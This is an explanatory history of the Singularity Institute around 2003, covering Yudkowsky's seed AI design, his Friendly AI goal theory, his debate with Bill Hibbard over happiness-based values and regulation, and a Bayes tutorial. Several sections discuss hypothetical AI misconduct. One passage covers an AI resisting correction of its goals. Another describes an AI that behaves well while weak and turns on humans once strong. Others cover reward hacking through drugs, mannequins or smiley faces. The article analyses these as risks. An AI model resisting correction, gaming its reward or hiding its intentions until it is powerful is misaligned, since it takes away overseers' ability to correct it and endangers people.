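# The Singularity Institute in 2003: from building a self-improving AI to a theory of Friendly AI

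## What was the Singularity Institute in 2003, and what did it plan to build?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity whose founders meant to build an artificial intelligence that could improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, aged twenty, founded it on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. The institute was based in the Atlanta area until it moved to California in February 2005, and it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

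Yudkowsky was blunter in correspondence. When Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist writer, asked in September 2000 whether the institute meant to study the coming Singularity or to exercise a belief system, he answered that it meant to do neither: "We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, quoted the reply and added that another futurist, John Smart, was already handling publicity and conferences.

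Futurists have used the word "Singularity" in several senses, but the institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), defined it narrowly as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Brain-computer interfaces or biological enhancement might in principle achieve this, but the institute chose AI, specifically what Yudkowsky called a seed AI. Yudkowsky (2001) defined this as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, in which gains in ability serve to produce further gains. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) had expected such a system to enhance itself until it could decide for itself what to do next. The goals of such an AI would matter a great deal. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals are benevolent and stay so as it changes itself, and he had written a book-length design for one, *Creating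 Friendly AI*, in 2001.

People argued over these plans on SL4, a mailing list that began in February 2000, some months before the institute was founded. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how startling ideas about future technology are. The list was moderated, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with advanced questions preferred to repeated discussion of the basics. Critics could still post there. On 9 May 2003 Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, sent the list a numbered critique of the institute's safety guidelines, and Yudkowsky answered it within six hours.

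### Money and people

The institute became a tax-exempt public charity in April 2001, but for its first two years Brian and Sabine Atkins, two of its three founders, supported its only researcher, the third founder, Yudkowsky. They paid for his $24,000-a-year research fellowship and let him live rent-free on property they owned. In November 2002 Brian Atkins announced that a long run of personal financial trouble had forced the couple to stop this support. He said they would stay on the board and that their view of the institute's worth had not changed.

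In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that another donor had given enough to support him for four months, starting that November. After that he needed about $32,000 a year to match the old arrangement, including housing. With $24,000 he could survive but would probably have to give up conferences. If nobody came forward, he would live on his savings until they ran dangerously low, then look for a job that left him some energy for the work. He said he would count that as failure, because nobody could realistically do the work part-time. He expected little from large foundations because he thought their committee members feared looking foolish to each other. He hoped instead for a rich individual or a small fund controlled by one person.

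The institute's tax filings show that it was very small. It filed its 2003 return on the IRS's *Form 990-EZ* (2003), a short form open only to organisations with gross receipts under $100,000 and year-end assets under $250,000. Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI—An Examination*, reviewed the filings from 2002 onwards and found that the grants the institute paid in 2002, 2003 and 2004 went to Yudkowsky for AI research. Reinhart also found a surplus in each of those years. At the end of 2004 the institute held about $32,450, roughly enough to fund the fellowship for one year by Yudkowsky's own estimate. Because Yudkowsky was a director and effectively an employee, the institute refused to pay him out of general donations, so donors who wanted to support the fellowship had to say so.

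Volunteers did much of the rest. Christian Rovner became volunteer coordinator in September 2002, and a mailing list for volunteers followed a month later. In the spring of 2003 the institute had only a written theory of the machine it planned to build. It still had no executive director and was looking for the programmers who might write a seed AI.

### The design

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the fullest account of that theory. Yudkowsky released the draft in April 2002, and the 113-page chapter appeared in 2007 in a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Its central claim is that intelligence has no single secret. Yudkowsky blamed the failures of earlier AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle, such as logic, parallelism or evolution, would explain the whole mind. He described a mind as a "supersystem" of many specialised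 parts that depend on each other.

Yudkowsky illustrated the usual mistake with arithmetic. In his example, engineers who do not know how a computer adds two 32-bit numbers try to reproduce the skill by storing facts, such as "two and two make four" and "twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven". Their table would need about eighteen billion billion entries. They would complain that addition takes endless common sense, when all they lack is the lower level, where numbers are strings of bits and a short rule combines them. He thought that AI programs which stored knowledge as a web of linked words had made the same error at several levels. If every word in such a program were given a random new name, nobody could work out which one used to mean "hamburger" and which "chair".

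His solution was to build a mind in five levels, each depending on the one below. To introduce the levels, he asked readers to close their eyes and immediately picture a triangular light bulb, without reasoning about it. He saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. He said the exercise illustrated the theory but was not evidence for it.

The bottom level is code, the functions and data structures that programmers write directly. Its counterpart in a person is the wiring of neurons. Careful designers use code only for elementary operations, not for anything that resembles thought. Yudkowsky believed good programmers were prone to a mistake here, because they are used to thinking a problem through and writing down the solution. In AI, that produces a program that solves one problem instead of a mind that can solve problems itself. The legitimate work at this level is mostly translating the brain's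 methods into ones that suit a computer chip. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a picture that forms in under a second takes fewer than 200 steps in sequence, however many run in parallel. A chip can run steps in sequence much faster, but far fewer in parallel. If the brain finds a memory by comparing the present scene with all its memories simultaneously, an AI would need another method, and Yudkowsky suggested a "fuzzy hash" that files similar memories in the same place. The AI might miss associations that a person finds obvious and have to compensate with longer chains of reasoning.

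The level above code is the sensory modalities, such as sight and hearing. A modality consists of layers of feature detectors. In vision, the early layers respond to contrast, and later ones use their output to detect edges, motion and shape. Yudkowsky's theory also requires the layers to work in reverse, as "feature controllers" that add detail to a general instruction until it becomes a mental image, such as that of the pyramid. He pointed to the cat's visual system, where about a million nerve fibres run from a relay station in the brain to the visual cortex and about ten million run back. He conceded that the neuroscience of the day allowed for feature controllers but did not require them.

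A mind with a sensory modality doesn't need to store endless rules. Someone who can picture two runners on a road can see that the one who overtakes is now nearer the finish, without needing a stored rule that says so. For an AI in its early stages, Yudkowsky would have replaced human eyesight with new senses designed for complex virtual environments inside the computer.

The third level holds concepts. A mind forms a concept by noticing what a group of experiences has in common and storing the pattern in long-term memory. The modality beneath works in both directions, so the concept does too. A mind can use "light bulb" to recognise a bulb in view or to shape an imagined one. Applying "triangular" to "light bulb" takes several hidden steps. Some process first picks out shape as the relevant part of "triangular" and ignores colour and line thickness. A flat triangle then conflicts with a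 solid bulb, so the triangle becomes a pyramid, a related solid shape. The mind also knows that bulbs are made of glass and that sharp glass cuts, so it rounds the edges. Yudkowsky called this process "holonic conflict resolution". Detail flows down through the layers, and each layer either resolves the conflicts it meets or passes them back up.

Thoughts are the fourth level, and the typical thought is a sentence. A thought arranges concepts into a structure that determines which concept applies to which. In the phrase "triangular light bulb", for example, triangularity applies to the bulb. A mind assembles each thought for one occasion and then discards it, but it keeps concepts and reuses them.

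Deliberation, the top level, is the use of sequences of thoughts to explain, predict, plan and design. Picturing the light bulb doesn't require deliberation, because the image comes to mind on its own. An engineer who had to manufacture the bulb would need to deliberate, thinking about where the filament goes or whether the corners will crack, and revising the image after each thought.

Roughly, programmers build the modalities, the AI learns its concepts, and it invents its thoughts on the spot. Yudkowsky thought that having all five levels would not be enough to make a mind, because the modalities and concepts also had to be the right ones. His motto for the whole project was "necessary but not sufficient". The hardest gap he identified was how to represent concepts so that they could recognise and alter sensory images, carry enough inner detail to combine with other concepts, and still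 be learnable from experience without too much computing. He suspected that solving these three problems together multiplies their difficulty. The paper is a guide to what a builder would have to work out, and is far from a specification.

### From general intelligence to seed AI

An AI that rewrites itself needs some understanding of itself, and Yudkowsky tried to define when it would have any. He imagined an AI named Aisa that notices which rules of thumb it uses in which situations, learns to predict which it will use, and shifts computing power to the ones that work. At that point, "Aisa is using rule X" is real knowledge. Aisa can properly say "I" once referring to itself changes what it does. The clearest case is planning, because the first step of a three-step plan is worthless unless Aisa expects its later self to carry out the other two.

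Yudkowsky listed ten advantages that might let an artificial mind outdo its makers. Before listing them, he described the strengths of the human brain, which has about a hundred trillion synapses working in parallel and a design that evolution has tested at great length. But evolution cannot plan ahead and keeps a change only if it helps immediately, so it cannot make two changes that are useful together but harmful separately. Deliberate thought also evolved very late, and the older parts of the brain have had no time to adapt to it.

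- It could have new senses. With a sense for program code, an AI of quite modest intelligence might program better than people, who have to reason about code in the abstract.
- It could blend deliberate and automatic thinking, as if a chess champion could write a search program and feed the results into his intuition.
- It could observe and change its own workings. People cannot watch themselves form a memory, let alone adjust a neuron.
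- It could absorb more hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures the prefrontal cortex grew sixfold, relative to other primates, over five million years; computing power that doubles every eighteen months covers the same ground in 3.9 years.
- Several AIs could share memories and skills directly, or pool their hardware in one large mind. Six people have a fair advantage over one person, he wrote, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.
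- Computers are good at things that neurons do badly, such as exact calculation and perfect copying.
- Chips run billions of steps in sequence each second, so simple trains of thought might go orders of magnitude faster than a person's.
- An AI would be free of urges that once helped our ancestors and now get in the way, like the taste for chocolate over lettuce.
- Its designers could use any good idea that evolution had no path to.
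- It could improve itself, and then use the improvement to improve itself again.

Yudkowsky divided any process of improvement into an improver and the material it works on. Human culture grows faster and faster because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, but the improver, the human brain, has stayed about the same. He called this weak self-improvement. In a seed AI, the material includes the improver. The AI's basic subsystems give it talents, which combine with experience to give it skills. One of those skills is programming, which it can use to rewrite the subsystems. If the AI later becomes more intelligent for any reason, it can go back and improve the parts it has already rewritten.

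He was cautious about how quickly this would happen. In the early stages the AI would do no more than an optimising compiler, which makes programs run faster. Later it might improve a few components, and then do a good share of the work while human programmers supplied nearly all the ideas. He did not predict that growth would be exponential at first, or assume that it could never become faster than exponential. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

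Yudkowsky's case that an AI would improve itself at all rests on parity with its makers. If people can build an AI about as intelligent as themselves, they have solved a programming problem, and it would be "biological chauvinism" to insist that their equal could never make progress on the same problem. This argument is hard to fault, but it assumes the difficult part, general intelligence, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. It also tells us little about speed, since a machine exactly as able as its makers adds only as much as one more researcher unless it runs faster or can grow. The argument for a dramatic outcome therefore depends heavily on the advantages of hardware and on the hope that each round of improvement makes the next one easier to find. The paper gives reasons why that could happen, but no way to estimate how large the effect would be.

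### Flare, and what became of the design

The only software the institute set out to write for this purpose was a programming language called Flare, a project it launched in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a reposted Wikipedia article, describes Flare as an open-source "annotative programming language" that borrowed from Python, Java, Lisp and several others, with specifications meant for the demands of seed AI. The institute cancelled it in 2003. The article attributes this to the growing attention to Friendly AI, and the shortage of money and programmers probably contributed. Yudkowsky's own theory had by then also reduced Flare's role. Ordinary human-written code breaks when one small thing changes, while brains tolerate errors. In *Levels of Organization*, he called a language that would close this gap a dream solution and probably too much to ask, and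 wrote that good tools "help with AI development but do not help with AI".

Nobody built the five-level mind either. The strong AI systems of 2026 came from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, a method that Yudkowsky had given a minor role. In 2002 he counted neural networks among the stand-alone techniques that might support the early stages of a real AI but could never substitute for one. He allowed that they could learn any problem that was smooth enough for the computing power available, but he did not regard that as general intelligence. He underestimated how much they would be able to learn this way. Other parts of his advice have aged better, especially his warning that programmers should not write an AI's concepts by hand but let it form them from a large, messy body of experience.

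AI now helps improve AI, but mostly by contributing to the research behind new models rather than by rewriting its own code, as a seed AI would have done.

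## Why did a theory of Friendliness come to stand before building the AI?

An AI that can rewrite itself can also rewrite its goals, so the institute had to work out what would keep them benevolent. Yudkowsky (2001) gave his first full answer that June in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He ruled out designs that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so its safety would have to come from its goals.

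### The goal system of 2001

The design separates supergoals, which the AI values for their own sake, from subgoals, which it values only because it expects them to serve a supergoal. In an example from the book's opening pages, two parties on an imaginary planet, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but the Dexters believe that driving on the right prevents them, while the Sinisters believe that driving on the left does. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic would start from the supergoal of preventing accidents, look at the evidence, and derive the subgoal of sending cars to one side. If the evidence changed, the subgoal would change too, without anyone having to rewrite the AI.

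In this system, the AI values subgoals only as means to its supergoal. It might gather computing power to help achieve the supergoal, but it would not value power for its own sake. The design therefore depends on having the right supergoal, and programmers will probably get it wrong at first. An ordinary goal-seeking program would then have a reason to resist correction. For example, if its goal is to prevent accidents at any cost, it would have reason to stop a programmer from substituting a more balanced goal, because the change would lead to more accidents.

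Yudkowsky's solution was to make the AI treat its supergoals as uncertain beliefs about what Friendliness is. Suppose the traffic AI closes every road, accidents fall to zero, and a programmer objects. The AI would count the objection as evidence that it had misunderstood Friendliness, revise its estimate, and derive new subgoals. It would have a reason to accept the correction, because a better estimate of Friendliness would help it do what it was already trying to do.

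This only deals with errors that the programmers notice. To find the others, the AI was to trace its goals back through the causes that had produced them. A goal might come from a line of code, the line from a programmer's typing, and the typing from what the programmer meant. If a typo had changed the line, the AI could see that the goal did not match the programmer's intention and discard the goal. It might also find that the intention rested on a factual mistake. Yudkowsky's ideal was a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, though he did not promise this.

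The plan had a large gap. To learn from an objection, the AI needs some idea of how a programmer's words relate to Friendliness, and to sort good causes from bad ones, it needs a standard for what makes a cause good. Yudkowsky discussed a story that sceptics might tell, in which an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computers and kills everyone. He replied that the story is persuasive because everyone who hears it already knows that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. An AI that fully understood that judgement might not need crude restrictions. That is reasonable, but most of the problem is giving an AI that understanding and making its actions depend on it.

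### How Yudkowsky remembered changing his mind

In September 2008 Yudkowsky described his early mistakes in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, now on LessWrong. These posts are the fullest account of why he put theory first. But he wrote them six to eight years after the events, partly to teach readers how to admit error, and he warned that he was unsure what order things had happened in, "let alone what year".

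*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how Yudkowsky's thinking changed in 2000. Since at least 1997, he had believed that any superintelligence would work out what was right and do it. He thought he had proved that building one was right if anything was. Then he realized that some people might prefer an AI that did not kill them even if life had no meaning, which would give them a reason to oppose his project and support a rival. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, was probably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for something Atkins would regret. He therefore set out to specify a fallback morality in case life had no meaning, which he considered unlikely. This work made him ask for the first time how to put a morality into a program without relying on a "mysterious essence of rightness".

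*My Naturalistic Awakening* describes Yudkowsky's thinking in 2001 and 2002. In 2001 he still regarded Friendliness as a precaution. If you did not know whether a design would be Friendly, he thought, you should choose another that you knew would be. He was not sure that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. After he released the draft of *Levels of Organization* in April 2002, a reader named Emil Gilliam asked whether his AI stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that a completely alien design would probably be too hard for engineers to understand and build. He later dismissed this answer as an excuse, comparing it to the belief, among people who do not understand flight, that a flying machine needs feathers.

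He recalled that trying to write a science-fiction story broke the habit. Its plot involved a physical effect, neither intelligent nor evolved, that worked across time to force a particular outcome. If C had to happen, so did B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. This gave him a third thing to compare with human intelligence and natural selection. Each of the three "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimization process.

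The idea of an optimization process mattered because the word "goal" had let Yudkowsky picture an agent wise enough to reconsider a bad goal. An optimization process needs only a model that links possible actions to outcomes and a function that ranks those outcomes. With a different function, the same machinery steers towards a different future, and no part of it checks whether the function is a good one. Yudkowsky reexamined the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, filling the universe with generic tools such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

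A reader, Roko, objected that many minds, including his own, do not work like this, and that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become optimizers. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not tidy optimizers. The objection is fair against a theory of all minds, but it doesn't defend the 1997 design, which was the kind of goal system Yudkowsky had in mind.

Yudkowsky dated this realisation to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Another reader remembered the change happening about a year earlier, but that is hard to fit with a story that begins after the April 2002 draft. Yudkowsky wrote that he now had to stop and say, "I'm not ready to write code." This was difficult because both lay audiences and other AI researchers respected people who had code, or who would write some once they had the money. He also gave up an argument he had once used, that projects slowing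 down for safety will lose to those that don't. Being the best available project doesn't help if the best is still not good enough to survive. He concluded that, while he was ignorant, the only policy that could have saved him was to refuse to go on until he knew it was safe.

This is a strong case against switching on a design that nobody can assess, but it is less clear that the theory has to be finished first. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, argued in the comments on the essay that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the theory to take longer than the first powerful AI, so anyone who waited for it was unlikely to be first. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness rules out many ways of building an AI and is not a module to add to a finished one, so research on it is a kind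 of AI research. Legg answered that, in that case, the institute was a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods.

Legg was right about the race. Other organisations, including his own, built powerful AI while the theory was unfinished. The institute therefore could not protect anyone just by being careful itself, though this doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that an AI without the theory is dangerous whoever builds it.

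Records from the time support the outline of his story, though the change looks less sudden in them. *Yudkowsky* (2005), an early repost of Wikipedia's article on the institute, puts the end of the Flare language within a year of its launch, sooner than the later version of the article does. It says the language was dropped because inventing one showed "an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". Yudkowsky had not given up on AI in December 2002. He wrote then that he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but that it would take at least a hundred million dollars a year to get started and that Moore's Law "goes on ticking".

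A talk he gave in 2003 supports the same conclusion. In "Foundations of Order", given at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, he described seed AI as a new builder of order, distinct from both emergence and biological evolution. He called humans a transitional form, intelligent beings built by evolution and living between an era dominated by evolution and one dominated by intelligence. An edited transcript was published as "Why We Need Friendly AI". The new title is only slight evidence, but it suggests he wanted readers to conclude from the comparison that Friendly AI was necessary.

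### Hibbard's machines that value happiness

The clearest evidence is the argument Yudkowsky had in May 2003 with Bill Hibbard, a researcher in Madison, Wisconsin. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that the institute's recommendations depended on words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken", which it had not rigorously defined. The 2001 definition of Friendliness required the AI to know most humans well enough to separate the layers of their minds common to the species from the personal ones, and to settle on a form of altruism based on the shared content. Hibbard argued that only a superintelligence could do that, and that the institute had not specified what values would guide the AI's learning before it became one.

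Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He called the 2001 design "confessedly incomplete" and said that a working theory would have to be described entirely in terms of things that physically exist, the sensory information available to the AI, and computations it can perform. He agreed that the theory would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI. He thought a young AI should not act in the real world at all or, if it had to, should do what the programmer said, perhaps with the power to veto an instruction. He knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them from scratch.

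Hibbard proposed instead that an AI's first values should be simple measures of human happiness. He believed that intelligence is fundamentally reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the behaviour that best satisfies a set of built-in values. Later that month he explained how to build the measures, by having a program learn to recognise happiness in facial expressions, voices and body language with techniques that already existed or soon would. Experience would then enrich this simple value, just as a baby's love for its mother begins with warmth, milk and smiles and grows more complex.

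Hibbard's proposal had an advantage over the institute's because a happiness detector could guide an AI's learning from the start. An AI cannot understand an instruction such as "be altruistic" until it has learned a great deal, and Hibbard held that it cannot learn without values to guide it.

Yudkowsky answered on 29 May that a drug that kept people blissful would satisfy the goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would earn its reward from smiling faces and cheerful voices, even manufactured ones. He added that nobody would see the flaw in advance, because the system would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical ability to replace humans or calculated that it would lose a fight against them. This second point is more troubling, because it means that an AI's makers can learn little from its good behaviour while it is weak about what it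 will do once it is strong.

Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky was describing a crude reflex, not an intelligent mind. He argued that intelligence means using a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of behaviour. An intelligent AI, in his view, would learn that human happiness goes with a loving family, good food, freedom, a meaningful job and friends, and would try to promote those. Hibbard said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet he had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

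The reply does not answer the objection. An AI can use prediction to work out what will follow from each action, but its values determine which results it pursues, and here a program that recognises happy faces and voices sets those values. An AI that predicted better would see more clearly that mannequins score higher than people with families and jobs, and it could make the mannequins even though it knew they were not people. Hibbard's marriage is a poor analogy because he presumably cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, and he gave no reason why a machine trained on the sound would come to care about the person. His stronger point was that the argument would count against any grounded definition of values, and Yudkowsky had none to offer.

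Hibbard found a better defence in June 2006, when Yudkowsky wrote of a galaxy tiled with molecular smiley faces. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser that such pictures cannot fool. He had also revised his design in 2004 so that the AI would keep relearning who was human and who was happy, and the humans it currently recognised would confirm or correct the result. This would probably rule out crude mannequins, but it is less clear that it would rule out everything else a superintelligence might find, because a recogniser learns from ordinary examples and a powerful optimizer may look for high scores in cases very unlike them.

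Yudkowsky maintained that the problem applied generally to supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and to reinforcement. Hibbard said that Yudkowsky had not shown this and was relying on specific examples. Yudkowsky devoted a later post, *Magical Categories*, to Hibbard's defence, and in it he retold a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken in cloudy weather. Yudkowsky had never traced the story to its source, and it may be a legend, but it illustrates how examples can fit a rule that nobody intended.

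The same worry appears in *HUMOR* (Yudkowsky, 2003), a joke sent to the list on 2 October. It is a "Friendly AI Critical Failure Table" for a role-playing game. Players who botch an attempt to build a Friendly AI roll three ten-sided dice and look up the total. On a 3, the AI takes any spoken request literally and grants it as a wish. On a 7, it treats people exactly as they expect it to, whether or not they want that. On a 19, it decides that history would have been kinder if intelligence had evolved from bonobos and adopts their morality. On a 22, everything works, except that the AI suffered unbearably throughout its childhood, and the people it imagined were real and died when it stopped imagining them. The two most likely totals, 16 and 17, are among the mildest. The AI either explodes or announces that tiny machines will permeate the Earth in seven minutes, after which nothing happens.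 Hardly any of these AIs are malicious. In most cases the project has built a powerful AI but defined its purpose slightly wrong.

### The dispute over law

Hibbard began his critique with politics. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and trusted the most advanced projects to have the researchers best able to handle the problem. Hibbard thought this naive. He argued that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing billions of dollars, and that the owners would choose the AIs' values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, working through elected government, could make the AIs serve everyone, as such movements had done with dangerous products and pollution.

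Yudkowsky thought accidents were the greater danger. Few people want to destroy the world on purpose, he replied, and anyone who tried to build an AI for private gain would lack the understanding to control it. Anyone with that understanding could give the AI goals that represented humanity fairly, including the capacity for moral growth, so there would be nothing to fight over. In June 2002 he had already written that the result could be the same whichever competent group built the seed AI. He assumed that people who understood how to build a benevolent AI would also want to build one, but he gave little reason to believe this.

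Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who co-edited the book containing *Levels of Organization*, suggested that the two men really disagreed about how fast AI would progress. In a "hard takeoff", one AI improves itself so fast that nobody has time to react, while in a "soft takeoff" progress is gradual and governments can respond. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He considered a ban technically impossible, because people would build outlaw AIs. He also put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, so he saw regulation as the best of a bad set of options. He answered the complaint that officials would not understand the designs by saying that designers would have to satisfy the inspectors, and that the government employed many very clever people. He thought that having to hide their computers and staff would slow projects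 that refused to cooperate.

Yudkowsky had a standing challenge for people who called for regulation. They had to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said that nobody had ever managed it. Hibbard made an attempt on 29 May. Any machine that learned and could perform at least N operations per second would have to have human happiness as its only initial value, with N at perhaps 10^15. (A single high-end AI chip of the 2020s reaches about that speed.)

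Hibbard gave most of his attention to enforcement. Under the strict version of his plan, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Powerful chips would contain hardware that detected when they were working together in large clusters and shut them down unless they had an inspection certificate. The police would cultivate informers, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. A looser version would license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams. Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of regulation and professionals would need to refine his ideas.

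Hibbard's draft was a serious answer to the challenge, but its weak point was the rule, which would have required every large project to adopt a goal Yudkowsky considered fatal. Yudkowsky replied with the mannequin objection and added that, if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. Hibbard retorted that a ban on reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

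In the same message Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process and for ordinary people, and said it reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He also cited a message from Samantha Atkins, a participant on the list, who had written that most Americans believe in demons, cannot find Iraq on a map and do not deserve such trust. The charge fits her message better than Yudkowsky's, which was about whether voters and legislators could judge a technical question. But Yudkowsky dismissed voters and legislators very readily, and he proposed no other check on people who were building an AI badly.

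Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how it would enforce its design without governments.

MIRI now also seeks government action, campaigning for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In November 2025 it published a draft agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and track chips to verify compliance. The methods resemble Hibbard's, but the aim is closer to the ban that both men rejected in 2003. A halt also avoids the problem that made Hibbard's draft fail, because a government can limit computing power without defining a safe goal.

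## Why did an AI institute publish a tutorial on Bayes' theorem?

In 2003, the year the institute gave up on Flare, Yudkowsky published *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem* on the web. This long introduction to probability teaches the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. He addressed it to "the curious and bewildered", especially people who had heard friends praise the theorem, looked it up, and found one equation with no hint of why anyone would care. Readers needed to be able to add, multiply and divide.

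Yudkowsky thought the existing explanations online were too abstract, so he made his interactive. Readers could work each problem on a small calculator built into the page. Christian Rovner, the institute's volunteer coordinator, supplied applets that let readers drag the edges of a bar and watch a probability change. The tutorial also included jokes, such as a mock question-and-answer box in which the question is where prior probabilities originally come from and the answer is "Never ask that question." A later copy, *Bayes' Theorem*, has a notice directing readers to a newer guide on the website Arbital and warning that some of the applets no longer work.

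### The screening problem

The main example concerns women aged forty who go for routine breast screening. One per cent of them have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80 per cent of the women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of those without it. If a woman's result is positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

In a group of 10,000 women, 100 would have cancer, and 80 of those would test positive. About 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer would also test positive.

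| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 950 | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,030 women who test positive, 80 have cancer, or 7.8 per cent. Most people guess far higher because they confuse this figure with the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, which is 80 per cent. The test is fairly accurate, but there are so many more healthy women that their false alarms far outnumber the real cases.

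The 1 per cent is the prior probability, the chance of cancer before the test. The 7.8 per cent is the posterior probability, the chance once the result is in. Bayes' theorem does the same calculation without the imaginary women:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

The vertical bar means "given". The top line is the share of all women who have cancer and test positive, and the bottom line is the share who test positive, with or without cancer.

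Odds make the arithmetic shorter. Before the test, the odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is about 8.3 times (80/9.6) as likely from a woman with cancer as from a woman without it. This likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives 8.3 to 99, or roughly 1 to 12, which is the same 7.8 per cent as before. Yudkowsky wanted readers to picture the evidence sliding the probability along a line from its starting point.

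He then changed the numbers to show how each one affects the answer. If the false alarm rate fell to one in a million, a positive result would make cancer 99.988 per cent likely. If the test came back positive for 80 per cent of healthy women as well as 80 per cent of sick ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the chance of cancer would stay at 1 per cent, so the test would be no more informative than a light that flashed at random. If the test never came back positive for a woman with cancer, a positive result would prove that she was healthy. The prior matters just as much. If only one woman in a million had breast cancer, a woman who tested positive on a similar test would still have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of having it.

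Yudkowsky also posed the problem using a barrel of plastic eggs. Forty per cent of the eggs contain pearls. Thirty per cent of the eggs with pearls are blue, and so are 10 per cent of the empty ones. A hundred eggs would therefore include twelve blue eggs with pearls and six blue eggs without, so a blue egg has a two-thirds chance of containing a pearl.

A negative mammogram is also evidence, and lowers the chance of cancer from 1 per cent to 0.22 per cent. A positive result occurs 10.3 per cent of the time and a negative one 89.7 per cent. The two posterior probabilities, weighted by these frequencies, average to the original 1 per cent. Yudkowsky called this the "Law of Conservation of Probability", a name he admitted was not standard. It means that nobody can reasonably expect a test to make them more confident on average, because anyone who expected that should already be more confident.

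### Do counts help people solve it?

Yudkowsky reported that only about 15 per cent of doctors get the screening problem right when it is stated in percentages, and that most answer between 70 and 80 per cent. He cited studies by Casscells and colleagues in 1978, Eddy in 1982, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in 1995. He compared these doctors to second-graders who are told that eighteen people got on a bus, then seven more, and answer "twenty-five" when asked the driver's age. The children can tell that the question calls for a procedure, but they have not connected the procedure to the question.

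Doctors did somewhat better, he wrote, with frequencies such as "800 out of 1000 women with breast cancer". They did best when the numbers all came from a single group of 10,000 women, with 46 per cent answering correctly. Psychologists call counts from a single group natural frequencies. They are easier to use because they already include the prior, which here is how rare cancer is. "Eighty of the hundred women with cancer" includes the fact that only a hundred of the 10,000 have it. Because "800 out of 1000" refers to a separate hypothetical group, the reader still has to allow for how rare cancer is.

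The figures need a small correction, because Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 participants were university students. But the same two psychologists also tested 48 doctors, in a study published in 1998. The doctors gave the right answer 10 per cent of the time with probabilities and 46 per cent with natural frequencies, which supports Yudkowsky's figure for doctors.

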